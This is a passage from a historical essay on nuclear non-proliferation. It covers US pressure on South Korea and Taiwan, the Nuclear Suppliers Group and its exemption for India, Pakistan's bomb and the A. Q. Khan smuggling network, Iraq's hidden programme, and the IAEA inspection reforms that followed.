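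South Korea soon looked for a way to withdraw. On 14 January 1976 its deputy prime minister told Sneider that Seoul had "come a long way" towards reversing its position but still wanted American assurances, according to *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976). The plan to buy the plant ended that month. France had helped by agreeing not to object to a cancellation if its company received compensation, and one French official remarked that "there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales".

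Historians disagree about how much of this was American coercion. Choi and Lee think that Park used the plant as a bargaining chip and held out for the most he could get. They note that he gave it up after President Gerald Ford had promised to keep American troops and tactical nuclear weapons in the country. The January cable supports their view. So does the intelligence assessment that Park had ordered a real weapons programme, because a real programme would have strengthened his bargaining position. The NPT probably mattered less. Burr points out that Park would have had to renounce it before taking the final steps to a bomb, which would have caused a crisis, but in 1975 American officials did not count on this to restrain him.

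American pressure stopped the plant, and Park suspended the weapons programme in December 1976. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* reports that some work continued afterwards, partly in response to American plans to withdraw more forces.

### Taiwan's repeated promises, 1973–1988

Taiwan took longer. It had ratified the NPT in 1970 and had a Canadian-supplied research reactor similar to CIRUS. Taiwan bought about 100 tonnes of South African uranium between 1972 and 1974, according to the Taipei Times (1999). The CIA judged in 1974 that Taiwan was running its nuclear programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device after about five years.

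In 1973 Taiwanese officials approached French and Belgian companies about a reprocessing plant. After American scientists and diplomats visited, the officials promised to stop. In the summer of 1976 the Ford administration learned that Taiwan was again talking to European firms, as the Carnegie Endowment (2007) recounts. Kissinger approved a formal protest, and on 14 September Premier Chiang Ching-kuo pledged that Taiwan would do no reprocessing.

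Taiwan already had a small laboratory that could separate plutonium. A Taiwanese atomic energy official later said it could produce only about 15 grams a year. At that rate the laboratory would have needed more than 500 years to collect 8 kilograms, but its staff could still have learned how to run a larger plant.

In January 1977 an American team and an IAEA inspector found suspicious activities at Taiwan's nuclear research institute. Inspectors also detected attempts that year to use the reactor's spent fuel outside the facility in violation of safeguards, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016). American officials secretly confronted Taiwan in 1976, 1977 and 1978, but the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* notes that they remained unsure whether it had really stopped.

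Inspectors had helped to expose Taiwan's activities of 1977, but the work continued. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of the institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States with evidence of it. His evidence, rather than inspections, led Washington to make Taiwan shut down the reactor and end the programme.

South Korea and Taiwan both depended on the United States for defence, reactors and fuel. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, count both cases as successes of American policy but doubt that Washington could repeat them as easily. The United States has supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while China and Russia have supplied 19. An American threat to withhold reactors is less effective when buyers can turn to other suppliers.

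### The buyers' complaint

Many developing countries saw the suppliers' group as a breach of Article IV's promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. A few industrial states had met in secret and decided which technology to withhold, even from countries that had joined the treaty and accepted full inspections. The group sent its guidelines to the IAEA for publication in 1978, partly to dispel talk of a "secret cartel".

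The suppliers reply that Article IV protects peaceful use only when it is consistent with the promise not to build weapons, and that it does not oblige any government to sell a particular plant to a particular buyer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?* describes the rules as conditions that help keep peaceful exports out of explosives and uninspected facilities. India's test had shown why suppliers might want such conditions.

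The reply is fair but incomplete, because for years the guidelines left countries outside the NPT with looser terms than its members. A country outside the treaty could buy a reactor and accept inspection of that reactor alone, while a member had to place all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. The group corrected this in 1992–93, when it made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new sales to non-nuclear-weapon states. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* records narrow exceptions for safety and for contracts signed before 3 April 1992. The group had now adopted the condition Canada argued for in 1975, and India could no longer buy reactors or fuel on the old terms.

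### The exemption for India

In 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a plan to reopen civil nuclear trade with India. Congress changed American law in 2006, and the United States then asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to change its rules. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to resist. On 6 September 2008 the group's 45 members agreed by consensus to exempt India from the full-scope safeguards rule.

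In return, India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and to put 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building under permanent safeguards. It promised to accept an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access, and to follow the group's export rules. It also reaffirmed its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. It did not have to give up any weapons or stop making fissile material for more.

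Supporters argued that sixteen years of refusing nuclear trade with India had not disarmed it, and that inspectors would now see more of its nuclear industry. They also pointed out that India, unlike Pakistan, had not spread weapons technology to other countries. Many American supporters also wanted India as a partner against a rising China, which had little to do with non-proliferation.

Opponents objected that India would get the benefits of NPT membership without giving up the bomb, while other countries had given up the right to build one partly to get those benefits. They also feared that the deal would help India build more weapons. India was short of uranium, so if it imported fuel for its power stations, it could use more of its own uranium for bombs. The suppliers could have required India to stop producing fissile material for weapons, but they accepted its support for talks on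 a future ban instead.

The supporters were right that the old rule had failed to change India's position, and no country has left the NPT over the exemption. But the group had waived its main condition for India, whose test had led to the group's creation, and got little restraint on weapons in return. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. China built it more reactors anyway, and defended the sales as part of an arrangement made before China joined the group.

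## Pakistan's bomb and the Khan smuggling network, 1972–2008

Pakistan decided to build a bomb in January 1972, more than two years before India's test. A month earlier it had lost a war to India, and with it East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, where more than half its people lived. President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto called the country's scientists to a secret meeting in Multan, which former Pakistani senator Farhatullah Babar describes in a book excerpt published by Dawn in January 2026. In Babar's account, Bhutto asked for a bomb in three years, and the scientists shouted that he would have it. I. H. Usmani, the chairman of the atomic energy commission, objected that Pakistan had no metallurgists and no steel industry. Bhutto replaced him at the same meeting with Munir Ahmad Khan, an engineer from the IAEA. Babar clearly admires Munir Khan and may have polished the story, but Usmani's caution was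 justified, since Pakistan did not run its first "cold" test, which tries out a bomb's workings without a nuclear explosion, until March 1983.

The commission first hoped to use plutonium, and France agreed to sell it a reprocessing plant. France backed out in 1978 under American pressure. By then Pakistan was enriching uranium, using designs that A. Q. Khan (no relation to the commission's chairman, Munir Ahmad Khan) had brought home from Europe.

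### What Khan took from the Netherlands

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm in May 1972. The firm was a subcontractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium with centrifuges. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that within a week he was visiting Urenco's plant at Almelo, without clearance but with his employers' consent. In September 1974, four months after India's test, he wrote to Bhutto offering his services. Later that year the Almelo plant asked him to translate documents on advanced German centrifuges and gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to them. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

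The contacts may have been as useful as the blueprints, because a country without the industry to make centrifuge parts needs to know who will sell them.

Accounts differ on which designs Khan stole. Laufer traces Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, to a German model. The Dutch Campaign against Arms Trade's *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005) cites the trade journal *Nuclear Fuel*, which linked the P-1 to a later Dutch design. A secret Dutch report of 1979 noted that Khan had had access to this design, but the version parliament received in 1980 omitted this fact.

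Dutch intelligence had watched Khan almost from the start, because he kept asking about matters outside his job. Ruud Lubbers, who was economy minister in 1975 and later prime minister, told Dutch radio that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go and follow him, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. Lubbers was one politician recalling events decades later, though Laufer also reports two American requests not to arrest Khan. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence, but an appeals court overturned the verdict two years later because he had never received a proper summons.

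### Buying parts that no list covered

In July 1976 Bhutto gave A. Q. Khan his own laboratory, independent of Munir Khan's commission. It enriched uranium for the first time in April 1978, at Kahuta. Pakistan had started seeking centrifuge equipment before A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands. In August 1975 a physicist at its embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company for inverters, the devices that control the speed of centrifuge motors.

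Pakistan's buyers got around the suppliers' trigger list by ordering components with other industrial uses, or materials at an earlier stage of manufacture. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) describes a later example. In July 1987 American agents arrested Pervez, a Pakistani who had tried to buy a very strong steel used in centrifuges and to bribe a customs official for the export licence. International controls covered tubes made of this steel, but raw bars needed a licence only if the exporter had reason to know that the buyer would use them for enrichment. If the buyer lied about their use, an honest exporter could legally sell the bars without a licence.

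The United States discovered only in 1978 how far Pakistan's enrichment project had progressed. That November, the United States and Britain asked other suppliers to withhold equipment from Pakistan, with the declared aim of trying to "delay" the programme. The United States sent about 300 such requests over the next three years, according to the National Security Archive. Williamson (1981), in *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan*, written for the American arms control agency, says the requests stopped shipments from France, West Germany, Norway and Switzerland. The agency claimed that tighter controls had delayed the enrichment programme by two years, according to Malik (2011), in *US & British Tried to Delay the Pakistani Nuclear Programme*. The agency was judging its own work, but the figure is plausible because Pakistan could not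 yet make many of the parts itself.

Other governments gave the United States limited help. An American ambassador who toured Europe in November 1979 found "little enthusiasm" for Washington's tougher line. The Netherlands had already let 6,500 specially hardened tubes go to Pakistan, according to *The Khan Affair* (U.S. Embassy in The Hague, 1980).

### American aid and the Afghan war

The United States cut off economic and military aid to Pakistan in April 1979 under the Symington Amendment, because the country had imported enrichment equipment for a plant without safeguards. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Pakistan became the route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance, and in 1981 Congress waived the amendment. One condition of the waiver was that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a bomb.

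American officials knew the programme was continuing. In July 1982 President Ronald Reagan sent a former deputy director of the CIA to confront Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, with evidence of secret purchases, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Congress passed two more laws in 1985. The Solarz Amendment required the United States to end aid to any government that illegally bought American goods for a nuclear weapons programme. The Pressler Amendment required the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device.

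After the Pervez arrest, Kenneth Adelman, who ran the arms control agency, wanted Reagan to cut aid to Pakistan. The State Department argued that this would weaken Reagan's position in talks with Moscow, which were at a critical stage. A senior American diplomat told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 per cent, although Zia had accepted a limit of 5 per cent in discussions with Reagan. Zia laughed off the charge and said Washington would have to accept his word. In January 1988 Reagan invoked the Solarz Amendment but immediately waived it, so aid continued.

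Reagan and then George H. W. Bush signed the Pressler certificate every year until October 1990, when Bush concluded that Pakistan had a bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Military sales stopped, including the sale of 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had partly paid for.

Many Pakistanis concluded that Washington had used their country and dropped it once Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989. A Pakistani nuclear historian disputes this in *The correct narrative on Pressler* (Dawn, 2017), writing that Pakistan's government had agreed to the Pressler amendment and knew that the certificates would last only as long as the aid package. Both accounts suggest that the timing of the sanctions had more to do with American strategy than with the state of Pakistan's programme. According to Laufer, Pakistan first had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb in the mid-1980s, and Washington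 issued several more certificates after that.

The 1990 cut-off of US aid did not persuade Pakistan to disarm, and Pakistan had strong reasons to keep going after losing East Pakistan in a war with a nuclear-capable neighbour. An earlier cut-off would have had a better chance, because Pakistan depended more on foreign parts in 1981 than in 1990. The United States did gain one thing during the aid years, since Pakistan did not test a weapon. Even that may owe little to the aid, because Pakistan held off for nearly eight more years without it.

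### The tests of May 1998

India announced three underground nuclear tests on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. Pakistan announced five on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May.

President Bill Clinton applied the Glenn Amendment, which no president had used before, to India on 13 May and to Pakistan on 30 May. It required the United States to end most foreign aid, arms sales and government credit, bar American banks from lending to either government, restrict exports of sensitive technology and oppose international loans (Grimmett, *Nuclear Sanctions*, 1999). The other G8 countries agreed to postpone international lending except for basic needs such as health and education, which held up $1.17 billion for India.

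The UN Security Council condemned the tests in Resolution 1172 on 6 June. It called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons and join the NPT but imposed no sanctions, and neither country complied.

The American penalties began to come off within seven weeks of Pakistan's first test.

| Date | What the United States lifted |
|---|---|
| 14 July 1998 | Bans on government credit for food and medicine |
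| 1 December 1998 | For up to a year: bans on trade finance, bank loans and military training, and opposition to some international loans to Pakistan |
| 27 October 1999 | Sanctions on specified programmes and commercial deals, under a law with no time limit |
| 22 September 2001 | The remaining nuclear sanctions |

The first change to the sanctions let American farmers bid to supply Pakistan with 365,000 tonnes of wheat, in a tender that closed the next day. In July, US officials also said they would abstain on an International Monetary Fund loan to Pakistan instead of opposing it. Clinton justified the December waivers by citing promises from India and Pakistan about further testing. The United States lifted the last sanctions eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it again needed Pakistan for a war in Afghanistan. The Carnegie Endowment's *Pakistan's Sanction Waivers*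 (2001) puts Pakistan's foreign debt at the time at $32 billion.

The Glenn Amendment was meant to deter nuclear tests by making sanctions automatic, but India and Pakistan both tested within three weeks. Pakistan went ahead even after Clinton imposed sanctions on India. It also had less American aid left to lose, since the Pressler Amendment had ended most of it in 1990. The sanctions were soon eased, which suggested that the punishment for another test would also be brief, though neither country has tested since.

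### How the buying network became a selling network

By the mid-1980s Khan's laboratory was moving to a faster centrifuge, the P-2, and had surplus parts from the older P-1. Laufer reports that Khan began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services missed the change because they believed he was still buying only for Pakistan.

Iran was the first known customer. In a Dubai hotel room in 1987, its officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs, according to openDemocracy. Laufer's chronology gives the same sum as the price of a shipment of more advanced parts in 1994 or 1995. By his count, Iran had received more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies by 1995, which gave it the start of its own enrichment programme. An Iraqi memo describes a 1990 offer of a bomb design and help with enrichment. Iraq apparently suspected a sting and declined.

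The sales to North Korea are the hardest to reconstruct. Khan visited the country at least 13 times, partly to get help with a Pakistani missile based on a North Korean one. Investigators suspect he provided centrifuges, drawings and advice in return, which may have helped North Korea's later uranium programme.

Libya was the biggest known buyer and the best documented, because it later opened its records. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) dates Libya's first meeting with Khan to January 1984, when Libya judged the technology too demanding and turned him down. It agreed to buy P-1 technology in 1991. The UN embargo of 1992, imposed over the Lockerbie airliner bombing rather than nuclear weapons, helped stop that deal, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Some of it later went to Iran, which reduced the embargo's benefit to non-proliferation.

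Libya tried again in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled P-1 machines and parts for 200 more. In 2000 it ordered 5,000 P-2 centrifuges and then raised the order to 10,000. At about 100 parts each, this meant a million parts. Khan's laboratory could not have supplied them, so the network spread the work among companies in several countries:

- In Malaysia, a precision engineering company signed a $13 million contract in December 2001 to make 25,000 aluminium components. Its representatives later said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.
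- In South Africa, a workshop built a system to run 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.
- In Turkey, two companies supplied centrifuge parts and electrical components, American officials told the Los Angeles Times (2004).
- In Dubai, front companies received the goods and sent them on, and Libyan staff attended week-long training courses.

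The IAEA found that entities in 13 countries, including Germany, Japan, Switzerland and Spain, helped make or ship the equipment for Libya. The network also supplied documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon, and about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich.

The Pakistani government says that Khan acted alone, but it is hard to believe that no one above him knew. In 1999 the government published an advertisement about procedures for nuclear exports that listed gas centrifuges among the equipment for sale. Military staff travelled with Khan to North Korea, and their ministry's programmes were exempt from normal export controls. None of this proves that the army ordered the sales, and Libya's payments, reportedly over $100 million, gave Khan a private motive.

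### The BBC China and Libya's decision

American intelligence had penetrated part of the network by 2000. President Pervez Musharraf pushed Khan out of his laboratory in March 2001 and later admitted that suspicions about the sales had been a critical factor. Deliveries to Libya continued for more than two years afterward because the factories and front companies no longer needed Khan at the laboratory.

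According to American officials, whose account OODA Loop reposted, the CIA had a source inside the Malaysian factory. Satellites followed one of its shipments to Dubai, where someone relabelled it "used machinery" and loaded it onto the BBC China, a German-owned ship. In October 2003 the owner diverted the ship to Taranto, Italy, at Germany's request, and inspectors there removed parts for about 1,000 centrifuges. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* identifies this as the factory's fourth shipment. The inspectors missed a container, which reached Libya on the same ship in March 2004 and which Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, reported himself.

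Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Libyan officials had first approached British intelligence in March, seven months before the seizure, after years under sanctions and as the United States prepared to invade Iraq. The Los Angeles Times says that the seizure spurred Libya's decision. The seizure probably hastened the decision, but its main effect was to make it much harder for Libya to bargain while hiding the centrifuge programme.

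Libya was still far from a bomb. The IAEA found that it had received no rotating parts for the large P-2 order, had enriched no uranium and lacked the ability to make weapon components. Libya had belonged to the NPT and accepted IAEA inspections throughout, yet it had concealed nuclear imports from inspectors since 1985. In March 2004 the agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement while praising its new cooperation. By September 2008 the agency considered the outstanding questions closed, though it described Libya's account of much of the older history only as "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when too little evidence survives to confirm a story.

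In a New York hotel room in 2003, the CIA's director showed Musharraf the details of Khan's activities, according to the Carnegie Council (2006). The American secretary of state telephoned Musharraf in January 2004, and on 4 February Khan confessed on Pakistani television. Musharraf pardoned him and kept him under house arrest, and Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question him in person.

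Watching Khan instead of arresting him in 1975 helped the CIA find the network's factory and smuggling route. An arrest then would have caught only one man, but it would also have kept his supplier contacts out of Pakistan. By 2003 the network had sold bomb designs, which searching ships could not recover. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including weapon design information, was in electronic form, and it could not establish how many copies existed.

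### The Proliferation Security Initiative and Resolution 1540

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, before the BBC China sailed. It was a response to an embarrassing incident in December 2002, when Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the United States had to let the ship go because no law forbade the sale.

The initiative is a set of principles that more than 100 governments have endorsed. These governments agree to search suspicious cargo in their own ports and waters and on ships that fly their flags, to consider other countries' requests to board those ships, and to share intelligence. They also train together. The United States has signed separate agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries where many owners register their ships, so that it can quickly get permission to board.

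The initiative creates no new right to stop a ship. On the high seas, a navy normally still needs consent from the country whose flag the ship flies, and China, among others, has not joined. The initiative also doesn't help much against military aircraft, such as the Pakistani cargo plane that American satellites detected being loaded with missile parts near Pyongyang in 2001. American officials have claimed the seizure of the BBC China's cargo as a success for the initiative, while others have described it as a separate operation. Either way, it relied on good intelligence, a telephone call and a cooperative shipowner. Governments rarely publish what they intercept, so outsiders can't tell how often this method works.

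UN Security Council Resolution 1540 addresses the other weakness the network had exploited, which was national law. The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004, twelve weeks after Khan's confession, and made it binding on every UN member, including those outside the NPT. Pakistan held a seat at the time and voted for it. The resolution obliges each state to:

- give no support to non-state actors that try to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
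- pass and enforce laws that forbid them to make, acquire or traffic in such weapons;
- account for and protect sensitive materials;
- control exports, transit, re-export and the brokers and financing behind them.

Pakistan passed an export control law in 2004, the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010, so a Malaysian factory making centrifuge parts today would be subject to licensing. American pressure and embarrassment over Khan probably influenced all three laws, so UN Security Council Resolution 1540 deserves only part of the credit. Anderson and colleagues count the resolution among the parts of the regime that the United States largely created and supported.

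Enforcement of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is weak. Each government decides what counts as "appropriate effective" controls and reports to a committee that has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone. A poor country with a busy port may pass a good law but have nobody who can recognise a centrifuge part. The resolution also defines a non-state actor as someone who acts without a state's lawful authority. If Pakistani leaders did approve Khan's dealings, the ban on trafficking by non-state actors would not clearly have covered him, although the duty to control exports would have. The resolution is therefore most useful against smugglers whose own governments want to stop them.

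### Did Libya's fate discourage disarmament?

In March 2011, with the Security Council's authorisation, NATO countries began bombing Gaddafi's forces during an uprising. Rebels killed him in October. By then North Korea's foreign ministry had already called the 2003 deal a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader drew a similar lesson. On this view, Gaddafi would have survived if he had had nuclear weapons, so no ruler at odds with the United States should disarm as he did.

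Gaddafi had no nuclear weapons to give up. He surrendered crates of centrifuge parts without rotors, and his engineers had failed for two decades to enrich any uranium. NATO would surely have hesitated to bomb a nuclear-armed Libya, but even if Gaddafi had kept the programme, he might still have had no bomb by 2011. He would also have faced eight more years of sanctions and perhaps an attack on the plant. The disarmament deal gave him trade and diplomatic recognition during those years.

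North Korea had tested twice, in 2006 and 2009, before the bombing of Libya began in 2011, so Libya cannot explain why it built the bomb. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 had already given weak governments reason to want one. Libya's fate more likely hardened positions than changed them. It did make deals like Gaddafi's harder to offer, because he had received no firm promise that the West would leave him in power, and after 2011 any government in his position would ask for one. Democratic governments would struggle to give a dictator that promise, and even more to keep it if he began killing his own people.

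## Iraq's hidden programme and the wider inspection powers that followed, 1981–2003

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, before it started running. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. The UN Security Council condemned the raid.

Israel did not trust the safeguards, and Iraq's leaders had given it reason to worry. In 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, called the purchase of a French reactor "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Israel first asked France to cancel the sale. Its agents then sabotaged the reactor's core in a French warehouse and probably killed scientists working on the project.

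### Did the strike delay Iraq?

France had refused to sell Iraq a reactor better suited to making plutonium than Osirak. Iraqi scientists expected Osirak to produce at most 2 kilograms of plutonium a year, the French about 4 and the Israelis about 8, while the CIA later suggested 1. At those rates, Iraq would have needed between one and eight years to collect 8 kilograms, the amount from which the IAEA assumes a bomb could be made, and would have had to avoid detection throughout.

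Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, thinks someone would have noticed if Iraq had used the Osiraq reactor to make plutonium for a weapon. Making enough for one weapon would have meant moving radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the site every day, and France could stop supplying fuel. But Iraq had kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. That October, American diplomats were asking Paris whether French officials could still get to the fuel, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). Some French technicians had stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

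Israeli leaders have long credited the raid with keeping the bomb from Iraq, and said so again in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait (Los Angeles Times, *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial*). The analyst Jeremy Tamsett makes the best case for this view. He argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, a route that proved too difficult to complete by 1991. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumes Osirak could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times Israel's own estimate. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program*, a 1983 CIA assessment, called the raid a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

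Records that American forces captured after 2003, and interviews with Iraqi scientists, support a less favourable view of the raid. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that it triggered a secret weapons programme "that did not previously exist", but also pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route. She found the earlier effort "directionless and disorganized". She writes in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that Osirak was meant to teach Iraqi scientists skills they could later use in a reactor without inspectors.

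Three months after the raid Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and later put him in charge of the programme. Jafar advised him to stay in the NPT: "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Reiter says the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The $10 billion figure looks doubtful, since Albright (1997) puts the cost of the enrichment work at "more than $1 billion" in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*.

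Saddam wanted a bomb before the raid. He was telling aides that he needed one from 1978 onwards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. But Jafar told inspectors that the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without the attack. Iraqi scientists had some reason to claim that Israel had provoked them, but the growth in staff and money fits his account. Israel probably destroyed a poor route to the bomb that France and the IAEA were monitoring, and Iraq replaced it with a better-funded, unmonitored one. Iraq might eventually have started a secret programme anyway, once it found that it could not cheat at Osirak.

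### What inspectors found in 1991

Before the 1991 war, the IAEA visited Tuwaitha twice a year. The areas it inspected covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). One inspector recalled, in an account published by the American laboratory PNNL, that visitors went under heavy escort to two or three facilities and that high earth banks hid the rest. Iraq was researching enrichment in nearby buildings, and it built its main enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, where inspectors had never been.

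The Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 gave the IAEA far wider powers in Iraq than it had anywhere else. Inspectors could visit undeclared sites that a new UN commission chose, often using intelligence from governments. Iraq first declared that it had nothing to report. Nine days later it listed some material and buildings but left out Tarmiya and the weapons development centre at Al Atheer.

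The first team reached Tarmiya in May. Iraq said the site made transformers, but its electricity supply was much too large for that. After the team left the country, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. These were magnets for electromagnetic separation, an enrichment method that the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned. The inspectors had mainly been looking for centrifuges. Albright reports that Iraq chose the older method partly because the main equipment was not on export control lists.

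On 28 June guards refused to let inspectors into a military camp to which Iraq had moved the equipment. Two of the team climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back gate. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many with their loads only partly covered.

Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme on 7 July. It also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some of it imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. Eleven days later the IAEA's board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement, its first such finding against any state.

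Iraq had also secretly made uranium fuel, irradiated it in a Soviet-supplied reactor at Tuwaitha and separated plutonium from it, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). It separated only a few grams, but inspectors had been visiting that reactor for years. Their accounts of nuclear material had balanced because they never included the secret fuel.

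In September inspectors seized papers from the weapons programme's offices in Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in the car park for days. Iraq still concealed much of the programme. In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had supervised it, fled the country. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, including evidence of a plan to build a bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors had not discovered this plan in four years in Iraq, despite their extraordinary powers.

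### How close was Iraq to a bomb?

Iraq's own enrichment plants were years away from producing enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, but its imported reactor fuel already contained some. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, the government ordered its scientists to use this fuel to build a weapon within six months.

| Goal | Source of the estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| One device from reactor fuel | Iraq's plan | Early 1991 |
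| One device from reactor fuel | IAEA inspectors, if Iraq solved its remaining technical problems | Middle or end of 1991 |
| First 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium from Tarmiya | Albright | 1992 at the earliest |
| Enough centrifuge-enriched uranium for one bomb | Jafar | 1993 or 1994 |
| Enough uranium for two bombs by both methods | Albright, as cited by Reiter | 1995 |

A warhead small enough for an Iraqi missile would have taken significantly longer. Reiter doubts that Iraq could have had a working weapon by 1991 by any route, because its scientists had not finished the design. CSIS overstates how close Iraq was when it credits the country with a complete design and about 36 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. The uranium was reactor fuel that inspectors had already recorded, and Iraq planned to enrich some of it further before using it.

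The bombing stopped the crash programme before Iraq had diverted any safeguarded fuel, according to the IAEA. Inspectors would probably have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit. But they came only twice a year, and Iraq had planned to finish within six months, so they might have detected the diversion too late to prevent the first bomb. Iraq would then have had no ready material left for another.

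### Using the old powers properly

The IAEA made its first reforms without a new treaty. Between 1991 and 1993 its board confirmed that the agency had to check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. In February 1992 the board reaffirmed the agency's right, already in the 1972 rules, to demand special inspections at undeclared sites. It also accepted that the agency could use information from other governments, including intelligence, to decide where to look.

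The board also dropped the 180-day deadline for design information. States now had to tell the IAEA about a new plant as soon as they decided to build it.

Special inspections have proved hard to use, because demanding one is close to a public accusation and inspectors still cannot force their way in. The agency has demanded one against a government's wishes only once, in North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused.

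Environmental sampling has been more useful. Inspectors wipe walls, floors and machines with small cotton cloths, which they seal in bags and send to a laboratory. Plants that handle uranium or plutonium shed microscopic particles that are very hard to clean away completely. The laboratory can measure the share of uranium-235 in a single particle. If an operator says a plant has never enriched uranium above 5 per cent and a swipe picks up particles at 50 per cent, the operator must explain the difference. Swipes can expose secret enrichment that a plant's material accounts would miss.

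A swipe sample cannot show how much nuclear material was present, and the particles it picks up may have come from elsewhere on second-hand equipment. Inspectors also need access to the right building to take one. In 1995 the IAEA's board approved routine swipe sampling at places inspectors could already enter.

Satellite images help inspectors choose other places to ask about. From about 2000, private companies sold images sharp enough to show individual buildings, so the IAEA no longer depended entirely on what governments chose to share. Analysts can look for new construction, cooling equipment or an unusually large power supply like Tarmiya's, but they cannot see inside buildings.

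### The Additional Protocol, clause by clause

Inspectors needed each state's consent for wider access. In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement for states to add to their existing safeguards agreements. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) explains that the protocol is meant to let inspectors give assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

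**Article 2** lists what a state must declare. It now includes:

- research on enrichment, reprocessing and reactors, even when it uses no nuclear material;
- every building on a nuclear site and what the building is for;
- factories that make sensitive items such as centrifuge rotors;
- uranium mines, ore mills and large stocks of uranium that is not yet pure enough for full safeguards;
- exports of specialised nuclear equipment, and imports if the agency asks;
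- plans for the nuclear industry over the next ten years.

Under these terms Iraq would have had to describe all of Tuwaitha, not just the quarter that inspectors knew about. It would surely have lied, but a government that lies in a longer declaration has more false statements to keep consistent, and inspectors can check more of what it says against satellite images, trade records and swipe samples. Article 3 requires the first declaration within 180 days and updates every year.

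**Articles 4 and 5** let inspectors visit any place on a nuclear site, along with mines, mills and closed facilities. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection. They can go to other declared locations, such as a centrifuge factory, to resolve a question about the state's declarations. They can also ask to take swipe samples anywhere else in the country. A state that cannot allow this must try to satisfy the agency in some other way. The agency may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", which reassured governments worried about endless visits.

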